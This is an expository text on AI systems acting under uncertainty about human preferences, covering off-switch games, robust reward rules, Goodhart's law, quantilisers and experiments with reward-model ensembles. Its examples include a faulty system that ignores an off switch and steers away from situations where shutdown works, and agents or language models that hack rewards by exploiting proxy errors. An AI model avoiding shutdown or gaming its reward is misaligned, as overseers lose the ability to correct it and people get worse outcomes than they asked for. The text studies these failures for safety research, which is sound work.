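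If the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, her orders look like mistakes, so the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that obeys every order. Suppose she turns down a good gamble because she has to pay a $25,000 deposit on Friday. An assistant whose candidate utility functions are all smooth power curves can't represent that reason, so it will attribute her refusal to carelessness or extreme risk aversion. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually got the full benefit of inferring her preferences. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

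They also found two respects in which a point estimate was safer than the posterior mean. First, a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameters that make her orders most probable, follows her first order whenever some possible reward would make it the best one, provided that the designer caps the size of the parameters. A robot using the posterior mean may refuse because its prior outweighs the order. Second, the maximum likelihood robot behaves the same whatever level of rationality its designer assumes she has, since changing that level only rescales the estimate. The posterior mean depends on the assumed level, which determines how much her orders count against the prior.

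The maximum likelihood robot should almost always agree with the first order it receives, which allows a simple check of its model. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for ten rounds and work out, for each order, whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations where the robot's model lacked relevant features, this robot did better than one without the check.

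*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose a robot's model of the world treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The robot sees the human choose the good action every time, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and then takes the bad action forever.

In Carey's main example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and can advise the system, which has the correct probabilities and treats her advice as evidence. But in 10% of cases a programmer has reversed one sign, so the system values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. In 5% of games the outcome is therefore worth −50 to her, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since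 no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value for her is negative whatever she does.

Giving her an off switch that the system may ignore doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 to it. Hard-coding the system to obey the switch does help, because she can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which gives her 0.9 on average. However, the faulty system will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey tries rewarding the system for shutting down, but then a system without the fault shuts down too. If the reward exactly matches what the system would otherwise have received, small differences decide its behaviour. It won't avoid the switch if doing so slightly lowers its reward, but it will if it has some minor use for the switch's parts.

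The posterior in this example is correct about everything it covers, but the formula that turns its parameters into rewards is wrong. Carey argues that for uncertainty alone to guarantee deference, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which no practical system can manage. A last-resort off switch should instead depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar view by considering agents that maximise the expected total of a single reward and can rewire that reward to a high constant. It proves that no reward function makes such agents meet all the standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of this kind. It proposes using several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out actions before the task reward counts.

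### Optimistic and pessimistic rules

A designer can also make the spread affect the choice without further learning, by changing the decision rule. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive two such rules for language models in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. As we saw, when the reward r is known, the KL penalty leads to multiplying a reply's reference probability by exp(r/β). They ask which single number, the *effective reward*, should replace r when the reward model gives a distribution.

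The optimistic answer comes from averaging the multipliers. If r has distribution p, the average multiplier is E[exp(r/β)], and the effective reward is the number that would produce it:

r_opt = β log E[exp(r/β)].

The exponential function curves upward, so high values of r raise the average more than low values lower it. The result is never below the mean μ.

For the pessimistic answer, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays for departing from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

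r_pess = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)}.

The best Q for the adversary is p reweighted towards low rewards, Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to 1. To find the minimum, we take the logarithm of Q*/p, which is −r/β − log C. Its average under Q* is the KL divergence, so the adversary's payment is −E_Q*[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q*[r] cancels the first term and leaves

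r_pess = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

which is never above the mean. For a normal distribution, the two formulas reduce to μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β.

Suppose β is 0.5, which makes the adjustment equal to the variance. Reply A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and reply B has a mean of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column assumes the two replies are equally likely under the reference model.

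| Rule | A | B | Trained model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | B, 3.3 times as likely as A |
| Optimistic | 2.25 | 4.85 | B, 181 times as likely as A |
| Pessimistic | 1.75 | 0.35 | A, 16 times as likely as B |

The pessimistic rule would favour B again if β were above about 1.7. As β grows, both formulas approach the mean, and as β approaches zero, the pessimistic one approaches the lowest reward that p allows. Hahami and colleagues use this to connect three existing ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean and minimum are the limits, and the third is the result when p is a normal distribution, with a multiplier that designers had previously tuned by hand.

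Hahami and colleagues present 1/2β as a principled value for that multiplier, but their argument depends on setting two different quantities equal. In the adversary's problem, β measures how much the designer distrusts the posterior, while in the KL penalty it measures how far the language model may move from its reference version. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal and say they tie them together for simplicity. A designer who sets them separately again has a number to tune.

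Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic rule maximises expected expected utility. The KL objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior is the same as using the mean reward, as before. The optimistic rule differs because it treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a reply counts as optimal and averages those probabilities instead, while the pessimistic rule doesn't assume that the posterior is accurate.

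The normal formula can also penalize uncertainty too heavily. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. With β = 0.25, the exact pessimistic value is −0.6, but the mean minus σ²/2β is about −3.5, far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even its width is hard to estimate, since with five models the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The rule also depends on the spread it uses being well calibrated.

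Normalisation is also harder here, because a constant added to one model's scores no longer cancels. Suppose one reward model scores replies A and B at 1 and 2, and another scores them at 2 and 0. Judged by its lowest score, A wins by 1 to 0. We can add 3 to both of the second model's scores without changing any comparison it predicts. Its scores become 5 and 3. The lowest scores are now 1 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. Before using a pessimistic rule, a developer therefore has to put the models' scores for each prompt on a common zero as well as a common scale.

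### Her attitude to risk and the assistant's caution

A pessimistic assistant can look like a risk-averse person, but the person's attitude to risk concerns which outcome she will get, while the assistant's caution concerns which utility curve is hers. Her attitude to risk is already part of each candidate curve. She can therefore be risk-averse on every curve while the assistant acts on the mean, or indifferent to risk while the assistant acts pessimistically.

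An assistant's caution about its own uncertainty can even conflict with the person's risk aversion. For example, a person might choose between a sure $30,000 and a 60% chance of $100,000. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the gamble has a utility of 0.60 on every curve, while the sure sum has a utility of 0.70, 0.55 or 0.30, depending on the curve. The assistant therefore knows the gamble's utility but is unsure of the sure sum's. The sure sum has the higher mean utility, 0.611 against 0.600. But with β = 0.5, the pessimistic rule lowers the sure sum's value to 0.596 and chooses the gamble, even though there is a 93% probability that the person is risk-averse.

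The result depends on which amounts' utilities we fixed. If we instead set the utility of $30,000 to 1 on every curve, each curve still describes the same preferences, but the sure sum is now the option with the known utility.

| Rule | Fix nothing and $100,000 | Fix nothing and $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean** | Sure sum (0.611 against 0.600) | Gamble (1.03 against 1.00) |
| **Pessimistic, β = 0.5** | Gamble (0.600 against 0.596) | Sure sum (1.00 against 0.98) |

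Her own risk aversion can't justify the pessimistic rule. Houlding treats uncertainty about her preferences as another lottery, and shows that a person who accepts the usual axioms for such lotteries should maximise the average of the candidate utility functions, once these are on a common scale. Anyone who wants more caution than that has to reject one of the axioms or doubt the posterior. Doubting the posterior is often reasonable, because an unmodelled bias can shift it a long way, but the amount of caution should then depend on how wrong the model might be rather than on her risk aversion.

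Applying the caution to changes from what she already has would make it more predictable. The assistant would then make a swap only when the expected gain was large enough to outweigh its uncertainty about her utilities. Suppose we keep u(100) = 1 and measure each option by its gain or loss on each curve relative to her current position. If she holds the $30,000, swapping it for the 60% gamble has a pessimistic value of −0.022, so the assistant doesn't swap. If she holds the gamble, swapping it for the $30,000 has a mean value of +0.011 but a pessimistic value of −0.004, so the assistant doesn't swap then either.

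## Does uncertainty stop over-optimisation? The arguments

An optimiser tends to pick options whose scores are too high. A posterior lets an assistant allow for this, and some researchers think a good enough posterior removes the danger of over-optimisation. Others reply that the assistant would still be optimising a wrong answer, only a more complicated one.

### The optimiser's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that the chosen option is worth less than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if all the options are equally valuable, the highest of 3 estimates is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and the highest of 30 by about 2. Real differences between the options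 reduce this disappointment, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper reported a disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

Their remedy is to put a prior on the true values, treat each estimate as noisy evidence, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. If the true values have mean 0 and variance s², and the noise has variance n², the posterior mean is

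estimate × s² / (s² + n²).

Suppose an assistant compares 100 options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and believes the noise in its estimates also has a standard deviation of 1. It therefore halves every estimate. The highest estimate is about 3.5 on average, so the assistant expects 1.8 from that option, and on average it gets that if it is right about the noise. If the noise really has a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate is about 5.6 on average. The assistant still halves it and expects 2.8, but gets only 1.1 on average, because it should have divided by five.

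Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so here the remedy affects only how much value the assistant expects from its choice. The remedy improves the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the options and 2 for the other half, the option with the highest raw estimate nearly always comes from the noisier half and is worth about 1.0, compared with about 2.0 for the option with the highest posterior mean.

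An assistant that is wrong about the noise might notice that its estimates vary too much, with a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 1.4. A hierarchical model can learn the prior from this spread. Smith and Winkler use one, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026). But the spread doesn't show whether the noise or the true values vary more than expected. If the assistant attributes the excess to the true values, it will expect 4.5 from the best option and still get 1.1. For online experiments, Mudd and colleagues (2025) reduce the dependence on the prior by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor.

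The curse makes the assistant expect too much, but it doesn't by itself make the person worse off. With 10,000 options instead of 100, the misinformed assistant would expect 4.3 and get 1.7, so the result still improves even though the disappointment grows. True utility falls as the score rises only if something else goes wrong.

### Armstrong's case for better utility functions

Researchers often discuss such failures as examples of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that the system neglects things designers know about human values but leave out of the utility function, and that maximising expected utility is not to blame.

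In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong imagines an agent with 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 features of the world. Investing x in a feature raises it to about √x, so returns diminish. People care about 105 of the features. The agent knows five of these but not which 100 of the other 1,000 matter, so each of the others has a one in ten chance of mattering. If the agent's goal is the average of the five known features, it invests 200 in each, which raises them to about 14, and leaves everything else at zero. If its goal is the average of all 105 features that matter, it does best by investing about 67 in each known feature and 0.67 in each of the others, so two thirds of the budget goes to features that it would ignore under the first goal.

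Armstrong then makes some of the unknown features harder to raise, so that they need 40 times as much investment. The averaging agent invests little in them, which could be disastrous if human value is *fragile*, meaning that losing one important thing can spoil the rest. Armstrong therefore replaces the average with the lowest value among the 105 features. If only a few features are hard to raise, the agent gambles that none of them matters, but if 40 are, at least one almost certainly matters, so the agent raises all of them. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it behaves cautiously because its utility function now includes the fragility of value.

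Uncertainty alone would not have produced this caution, as Armstrong shows in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019). Let V be the proxy, U the true utility and W = U − V the error. If the agent considers any error W exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel:

E[U] = V + E[W] = V.

The agent therefore maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts, however large the errors might be.

People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe something stronger, that maximising the proxy would be worse than leaving things alone. In Armstrong's example, a factory that maximises its output of straight pieces of metal makes fewer real nails. This belief breaks the symmetry. Suppose a default plan scores 1 without error, while the plan that scores highest on the proxy scores 5, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4. If the agent learns that the highest-scoring plan is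 worse than the default, it can rule out every error above −4, and that plan's expected utility drops from 5 to −1.1.

One reader objected that the agent would find a different plan with a very high score. If a second plan scores 4.9 and its error is unrelated to the first plan's, its expected utility is still 4.9. If the two errors are the same size, the agent would prefer the default only if their correlation was above about 0.64. To use Armstrong's extra fact, a designer therefore also needs to know how the errors of different plans are related.

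### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the kind of Goodhart failure that the optimiser's curse describes. Demski (2019) withdraws the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, arguing that if a roughly correct utility function is unsafe to optimise hard, a weighted mixture of such functions is probably unsafe too, because the mixture is another roughly correct function. Expected expected utility fits this argument because it uses only the posterior mean, which is such a mixture. The mean may be closer to the truth than any candidate, but Demski expects this only to delay the failure until optimisation is stronger.

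The second argument is that guarantees for Bayesian methods usually need *realisability*, the assumption that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Without it, an assistant can keep overestimating even after many of its estimates have turned out too high. Demski therefore thinks that calibration matters more than Bayesian updating, since a calibrated assistant would correct the error after enough overestimates. But calibration depends on experience, and an optimiser tends to reach extreme options of a kind it has rarely or never seen.

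Including the true utility function among the hypotheses isn't enough either. A candidate's probability determines the rate at which the assistant trades that candidate's utility against the others', but doesn't guarantee that the chosen option provides any of that utility. Demski roughly estimates that, in the worst case, the true utility function needs a probability above one half to guarantee that the result reflects it at all. Below that, the assistant might find an option that is excellent on all the other candidates and as bad as possible on the true one.

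Armstrong replied that this calculation assumes utility is roughly linear in resources. If the true function falls steeply when something important is missing, the assistant has a strong reason to preserve that thing. To satisfy realisability, Armstrong proposes defining the desired utility function as the result of a specified procedure for interpreting human preferences, so that it is among the hypotheses by construction. Demski would rather have methods that don't need the truth to be among the hypotheses, partly because people may not have exact utility functions.

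### Testing both on two utility functions

Suppose the assistant must divide $100,000 of our person's money between her pension and her children's education. There are two candidate utility functions, one in which only the pension matters and one in which only education does. Each runs from 0, when the thing that matters receives nothing, to 1, when it receives the full $100,000. The table shows how much education receives and her utility if only education matters to her.

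| Probability that education matters | Linear returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 (utility 0) | $31,000 (utility 0.55) |
| 10% | $0 (utility 0) | $1,200 (utility 0.11) |
| 5% | $0 (utility 0) | $280 (utility 0.05) |

Demski is right if returns are linear. The assistant spends everything on the pension even when it is only 60% sure, because every dollar spent there has a higher expected value. Diminishing returns make it hedge, as Armstrong says, but it still spends very little on a candidate with a low probability.

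Steeper losses could give an unlikely candidate more protection. Suppose education needs at least $20,000, and anything less is a disaster on the second candidate function, which has a probability of 5%. Setting that sum aside lowers expected pension utility by 0.95 × (1 − √0.8), or 0.10. The assistant will do it only if the disaster would lower utility on the second function by more than 2.0, twice the range of the first. If the designer scales both functions from 0 to 1, no loss can be greater than 1, so the assistant lets the disaster happen. It would protect education only if the second function's probability was above about 10%. Armstrong's answer therefore requires a scale on which the possible loss is larger for some candidates than for others, and our person's answers about gambles do not provide one.

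Demski also suggests a more hopeful argument. Candidates with a substantial probability usually have it because they fit the same evidence, so they should be alike in many ways. For example, all our person's candidate curves rise with money, so the assistant would never throw away her savings to raise her utility according to one of them. But the evidence makes the candidates alike only in the cases it covers, and Demski doubts that this is enough.

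In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong accepted that the problem remains whenever the utility function leaves out an important variable. A reader of Armstrong's earlier post gives an example. Someone's true utility is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so she has never noticed that it matters. Raising x from 2 to 10 increases her utility from 22 to 30. But x and y use the same resources and cannot add up to more than 20, so raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and leaves her with a utility of 20. A distribution over how much x is worth to her would not help, because it would still leave out y.

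Armstrong also concedes that misclassifying a variable can be disastrous, for example by treating something necessary as merely nice to have. But the Bayesian average can tolerate some error in how many variables of each kind matter, and Armstrong prefers it to maximising the lowest utility among the candidates, which may sacrifice almost anything for a tiny chance of improving the worst case. A designer with a good reason for more caution can build it into the utility functions or their probabilities. This works if the designer can put numbers on the reason, but people often want a cautious rule because they can't. One reader pointed out that this approach also fails against an opponent. If someone places landmines where they expect a vehicle to go, the driver has to plan for the worst placement.

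### What learning converges to when every candidate is wrong

We have already seen that an assistant can become almost certain of a wrong candidate when the true one is missing. On average, each answer changes the logarithm of the odds between two candidates A and B by

KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A),

where each KL divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts the answers. The posterior therefore concentrates on the candidate that best predicts the answers to the questions the assistant asks. This candidate need not be the best guide to any other decision.

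Suppose, as before, that our person's true exponent is 0.7, but the assistant considers only 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. It gives these equal prior probabilities and uses the usual logistic response model with β = 10. It repeatedly offers her a choice between the coin toss and a sure sum, and her answers are independent.

| Sure sum | How often she takes it | Prediction for 0.5 | Prediction for 1.0 | Where the posterior goes |
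|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 15% | 37% | 5% | 1.0 |
| $30,000 | 33% | 62% | 12% | Nearly a tie |
| $45,000 | 67% | 85% | 38% | 0.5 |

The assistant becomes almost certain that she is indifferent to risk if it always asks about $20,000, and that she is strongly averse to it if it always asks about $45,000. Both conclusions are wrong, and which one the assistant reaches depends on the amount it asks about.

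With questions about $30,000, the assistant is more than 95% sure of either 0.5 or 1.0 after 100 answers in about five interviews out of six, instead of reaching a cautious compromise. Which of the two it favours is close to chance. This is a version of Demski's warning that beliefs may keep swinging instead of settling when no hypothesis is true. Adding 0.7 to the candidates would fix this example, but a designer can add only the possibilities she thinks of.

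### Errors that all the candidates share

The spread of the posterior shows how much the candidates disagree, so it can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose three reward models score a reply at 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, but it is really worth 0. The variance of these scores is at most 0.01. With β = 0.5, the pessimistic formula from the previous section subtracts the variance from the mean, so the reply's score falls from 2.6 to 2.59. The models score another reply at 1, 2 and 3. It is really worth 2, but the formula lowers its score to 1 or slightly more. The assistant therefore picks the worthless reply, which the penalty has made look like the safer choice.

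We can write each model's score as

true value + shared error + individual error.

Averaging many models removes their individual errors but leaves the errors they share. We return to the 100 options, now with true values, shared errors and individual errors that each have a standard deviation of 1. The assistant treats all errors as individual. With five models, it expects 3.1 from the option it rates highest and gets 1.7. With 100 models, it expects 3.5 and gets 1.8. The extra models hardly improve the result, but they make the assistant more confident.

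Shared errors can come from the data, the response model or the prior. If annotators tend to prefer confident replies, every model that fits their choices will overrate confidence. Our person's 16 answers about even chances had the same effect. There, too, a designer could have added the bias to the model as another unknown, but only after thinking of it. The next section covers experiments with ensembles, which measure how often models share their errors.

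### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage from optimisation also depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed but true utility is not, a language model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet be no more useful than the reference model.

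For example, suppose the reference model produces a reply scoring above t with probability 1/t², and that all such extreme scores are errors. A new model gives a reply scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behaves like the reference. This raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.08. A model that gives a reply scoring above one million one time in 100,000 also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. The KL penalty therefore hardly discourages this strategy, and nearly all the model's replies are no better than before.

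Light-tailed errors are much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent of true utility, and replies can be arbitrarily good, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. A similar result holds without a KL penalty, when a system accepts any option that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, true utility keeps rising if the errors are light-tailed, but returns to the average of all the options if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed.

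In principle, a Bayesian assistant can allow for heavy-tailed errors by discounting extreme scores. Suppose the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. An option that scores 3 is then worth about 1.0 on average, and one that scores 10 only about 0.4. An assistant that uses this error distribution will choose the option that scores 3. One that assumes normal errors with the same variance will value the two options at 0.75 and 2.5 and choose the worse one. The two error distributions can look similar in ordinary data but differ greatly in the extremes, where the optimiser searches.

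The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. The Starling 7B reward model's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for text with unusually high scores, but a model that used the best example 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. These tests measured the scores, and the errors within them might behave differently. Kwa and colleagues' favourable results also require the errors to be independent of true utility, which they doubt is the case in practice.

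They note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. Utilities from standard gambles are bounded because the anchors keep them between 0 and 1. This prevents one wrong score from outweighing everything else, but the assistant can still give a score of 1 to an option worth 0.

### Choosing at random among good options

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation itself. It starts from a reference distribution of options that the designer considers fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take. It chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution, instead of taking the single best option.

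With q = 1%, no option can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. If one option in a million is a disaster with a very high score, a maximiser that can find it will always choose it, while the quantiliser will choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which options have misleading scores. It also rules out the strategy that the KL penalty allowed, which made a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times as likely.

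A quantiliser does worse than simply picking the best-scoring option when the score is reliable. In our example with 100 options and noise of standard deviation 2, the best-scoring option is worth 1.1 on average, and a random choice from the top ten is worth about 0.8. Sufficiently heavy-tailed errors are also a problem for a quantiliser. Choosing from a smaller and smaller top fraction is the same as raising a threshold, so by the result of Kwa and colleagues its choices eventually become no better than the reference, although it still avoids making the worst options common.

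The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. If an assistant quantilises ten successive choices with q = 10%, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but requires a reference distribution over plans.

Demski likes quantilisation because a designer who is more certain of the utility function can safely use a smaller q and optimise harder. On this view, even an accurate posterior justifies only a limited amount of optimisation. This conflicts with Armstrong's view, since an assistant whose posterior includes everything relevant has no reason to choose at random. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could build such a posterior, and Demski's doubts seem justified for any assistant that is a small part of the world it has to model.

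### Leaving some options unranked

Some researchers would drop the completeness axiom for the assistant's own ranking. Like Wang and Boutilier's program, the assistant could keep a *set* of utility functions without probabilities, but it would prefer one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Even an improbable function could therefore block a preference. With exponents from 0.3 to 1.0, our person's utility for $30,000 lies between 0.30 and 0.70. The assistant would then not rank a sure $30,000 against any chance of $100,000 between 30% and 70%, and could ask her instead.

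Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues for such incomplete rankings on ethical grounds. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that together form a cycle, for example ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. No single ranking can satisfy all of them. A system could instead use a probability distribution over rankings, but Eckersley proves that with n principles in a cycle, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. In the example, every ranking violates at least one of the three principles, so at least one principle has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated. No distribution over rankings can therefore represent the beliefs of someone who is 90% sure of each principle.

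A system still needs a rule for what to do when its ranking is incomplete. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, asking for supervision and choosing at random, and considers none of them ideal. Choosing at random can lose money. The assistant could swap our person's $30,000 for the coin toss and then the toss for $29,000, because its candidates differ on whether each swap is an improvement, though all of them rank $30,000 above $29,000. Keeping what she has unless every candidate ranks a change higher prevents this, but may also rule out many changes that would help her.

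Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved this, and in the off-switch game uncertainty was not always enough to make the robot defer to a person who made mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues give up a different axiom, continuity, so that a system will accept being shut down. If a system weighs a shutdown instruction against its task, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. They therefore give the instruction *lexical priority*, the same kind of strict ordering that *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes for its safety rewards. This violates continuity because no gain on the task could compensate for even a tiny risk of disobeying. The rule doesn't depend on how accurately the system has estimated the value of its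 task.

Neither approach reveals an error that every function in the set shares. If they all score the worthless reply at about 2.6 and another reply at 2 or less, the assistant has no reason to ask which is better. Lexical priority would let a person stop the assistant, but she would have to notice the mistake herself.

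## What experiments show about optimising against uncertain rewards

A posterior protects an assistant better when its candidate functions rarely make the same mistakes and when they disagree where those mistakes are. To measure this protection, researchers need to know the true value of whatever the optimiser picks, so most experiments on language models replace the person with another reward model.

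### A stand-in for human judgement

Later experiments follow the design Gao and colleagues used in 2023. Researchers treat the scores of a large reward model, the *gold scorer*, as the truth. They label the reply with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and some reverse a fraction of these labels to imitate careless annotators. They then train a smaller proxy reward model on the labels alone, optimise a language model against it by increasing amounts, and plot the proxy and gold scores.

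The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the language model generates N replies to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.6 for 4 replies, 1.8 for 16 and 5.0 for 405. Reinforcement learning can produce much larger divergences.

If d is the square root of that divergence, Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-N sampling the gold score rises by about

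d × (c − k × d),

where c measures how fast the score improves at first and k how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. With c = 1 and k = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 replies. It returns to its starting value at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. A method that prevents over-optimisation should make the peak higher, move it further out or remove it.

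This design measures whether a proxy recovers the gold scorer's preferences, which may differ from people's. Developers usually fit the gold scorer to human comparisons, so if annotators overrate confident replies, growing overconfidence will score as an improvement. The simulated labels are also much simpler than human answers, because they contain no probability weighting or loss aversion and any errors are usually random. The size of a fall in the gold score is hard to interpret because nobody has used gambles to measure what a point is worth.

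The choice of gold scorer can matter a great deal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two scorers from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those open-ended prompts, a proxy that learned to agree with one scorer would tend to disagree with the other.

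Afrin and Shihab also show the effect of random noise in the gold scorer. The same noise enters every proxy's measured error, so the proxies appear to share an error that actually comes from the gold scorer, but the amount they disagree with each other does not change. Noise in the gold scorer therefore makes ensembles look less useful than they are, while a bias that it shares with the proxies makes them look more useful.

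Researchers can remove the noise by measuring each proxy's error against two gold scorers and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements. This works only if the scorers' errors are independent of each other and of the proxies' errors, which is doubtful for two similar language models. Problems with checkable answers, such as those in GSM8K, need no gold scorer, but they measure whether an answer is correct rather than how much a person values it.

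### Results up to 2024

An early experiment on acting under an uncertain reward used a simulated robot instead of a language model. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants. They assume she is more likely to write a given function if optimising it produces good results in the environments she had in mind.

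In their main example, the designer has maps of grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later meets lava. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the posterior on that reward stays wide. The robot plans for the worst case among sampled reward functions and goes round the lava. The penalty on the posterior's spread protects the robot. If the prior on the reward for lava is centred on zero, a robot that used the posterior mean would treat lava as harmless.

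In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2024) tested a similarly cautious approach on language models. They used a gold scorer to compare a single proxy with ensembles that used their average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a multiple of the variance. The last two rules, which are more cautious, almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-N sampling, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

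In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text) than when the members differed only in their fine-tuning. But members of the separately pretrained ensembles still shared some errors, which the optimiser exploited.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error, and that using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang and colleagues used Laplace-LoRA, which starts from one trained reward model and fits a Gaussian posterior to a small set of added weights. Penalising this uncertainty reduced over-optimisation under best-of-N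 sampling. Laplace-LoRA's linear approximation keeps each score's posterior mean equal to the original model's score, so the gain must have come from the penalty.

These results favour penalties, but they don't explain why penalising disagreement should work if disagreement is only weakly correlated with error. The penalty may only need to be accurate for the replies that an optimiser would otherwise exploit, which are too few to affect the average correlation much.

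### Averaging several judges

An ensemble's average score plays the role of a posterior mean. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much such averaging can achieve. Suppose J judges, each a model that scores replies, make errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ. Their average score is then as accurate as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

judges with independent errors. If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges can be worth more than two. In one of the paper's tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That test measured errors against another learned scorer, however, and noise in that scorer would have made the judges look less independent than they were.

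A longer search can cancel this benefit. For errors with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the chosen reply's score overstates its quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log N),

apart from any constant error on that prompt. Here v describes the spread of the error in the average score, and equals its variance if the errors are normal. By this bound, if four judges are worth 1.5, letting them choose from about 180 replies is as risky as letting one judge choose from 32.

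Afrin and Shihab then tested five judges on GSM8K, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each rule for combining the judges' scores picked one. On 120 test problems, the best single judge picked 9 correct answers, and the plain average of all five picked 12. A perfect rule would have picked 44. Compared with the typical single judge, averaging raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the inflation in the chosen answers' scores.

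Subtracting a penalty for disagreement and using the lowest of the five scores each raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 13. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points, so the gain in this experiment came from averaging, with no clear evidence that the penalty added anything. The answers came from a model that solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

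### When a penalty on disagreement works

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a much larger effect. A simulated agent moves around a grid, gaining 10 points for reaching the goal and losing 0.1 for each step. Certain squares are traps. The agent receives 4 points for entering a trap, although the true objective penalises it. Because the agent can leave and return, an ordinary learning algorithm collects this reward repeatedly.

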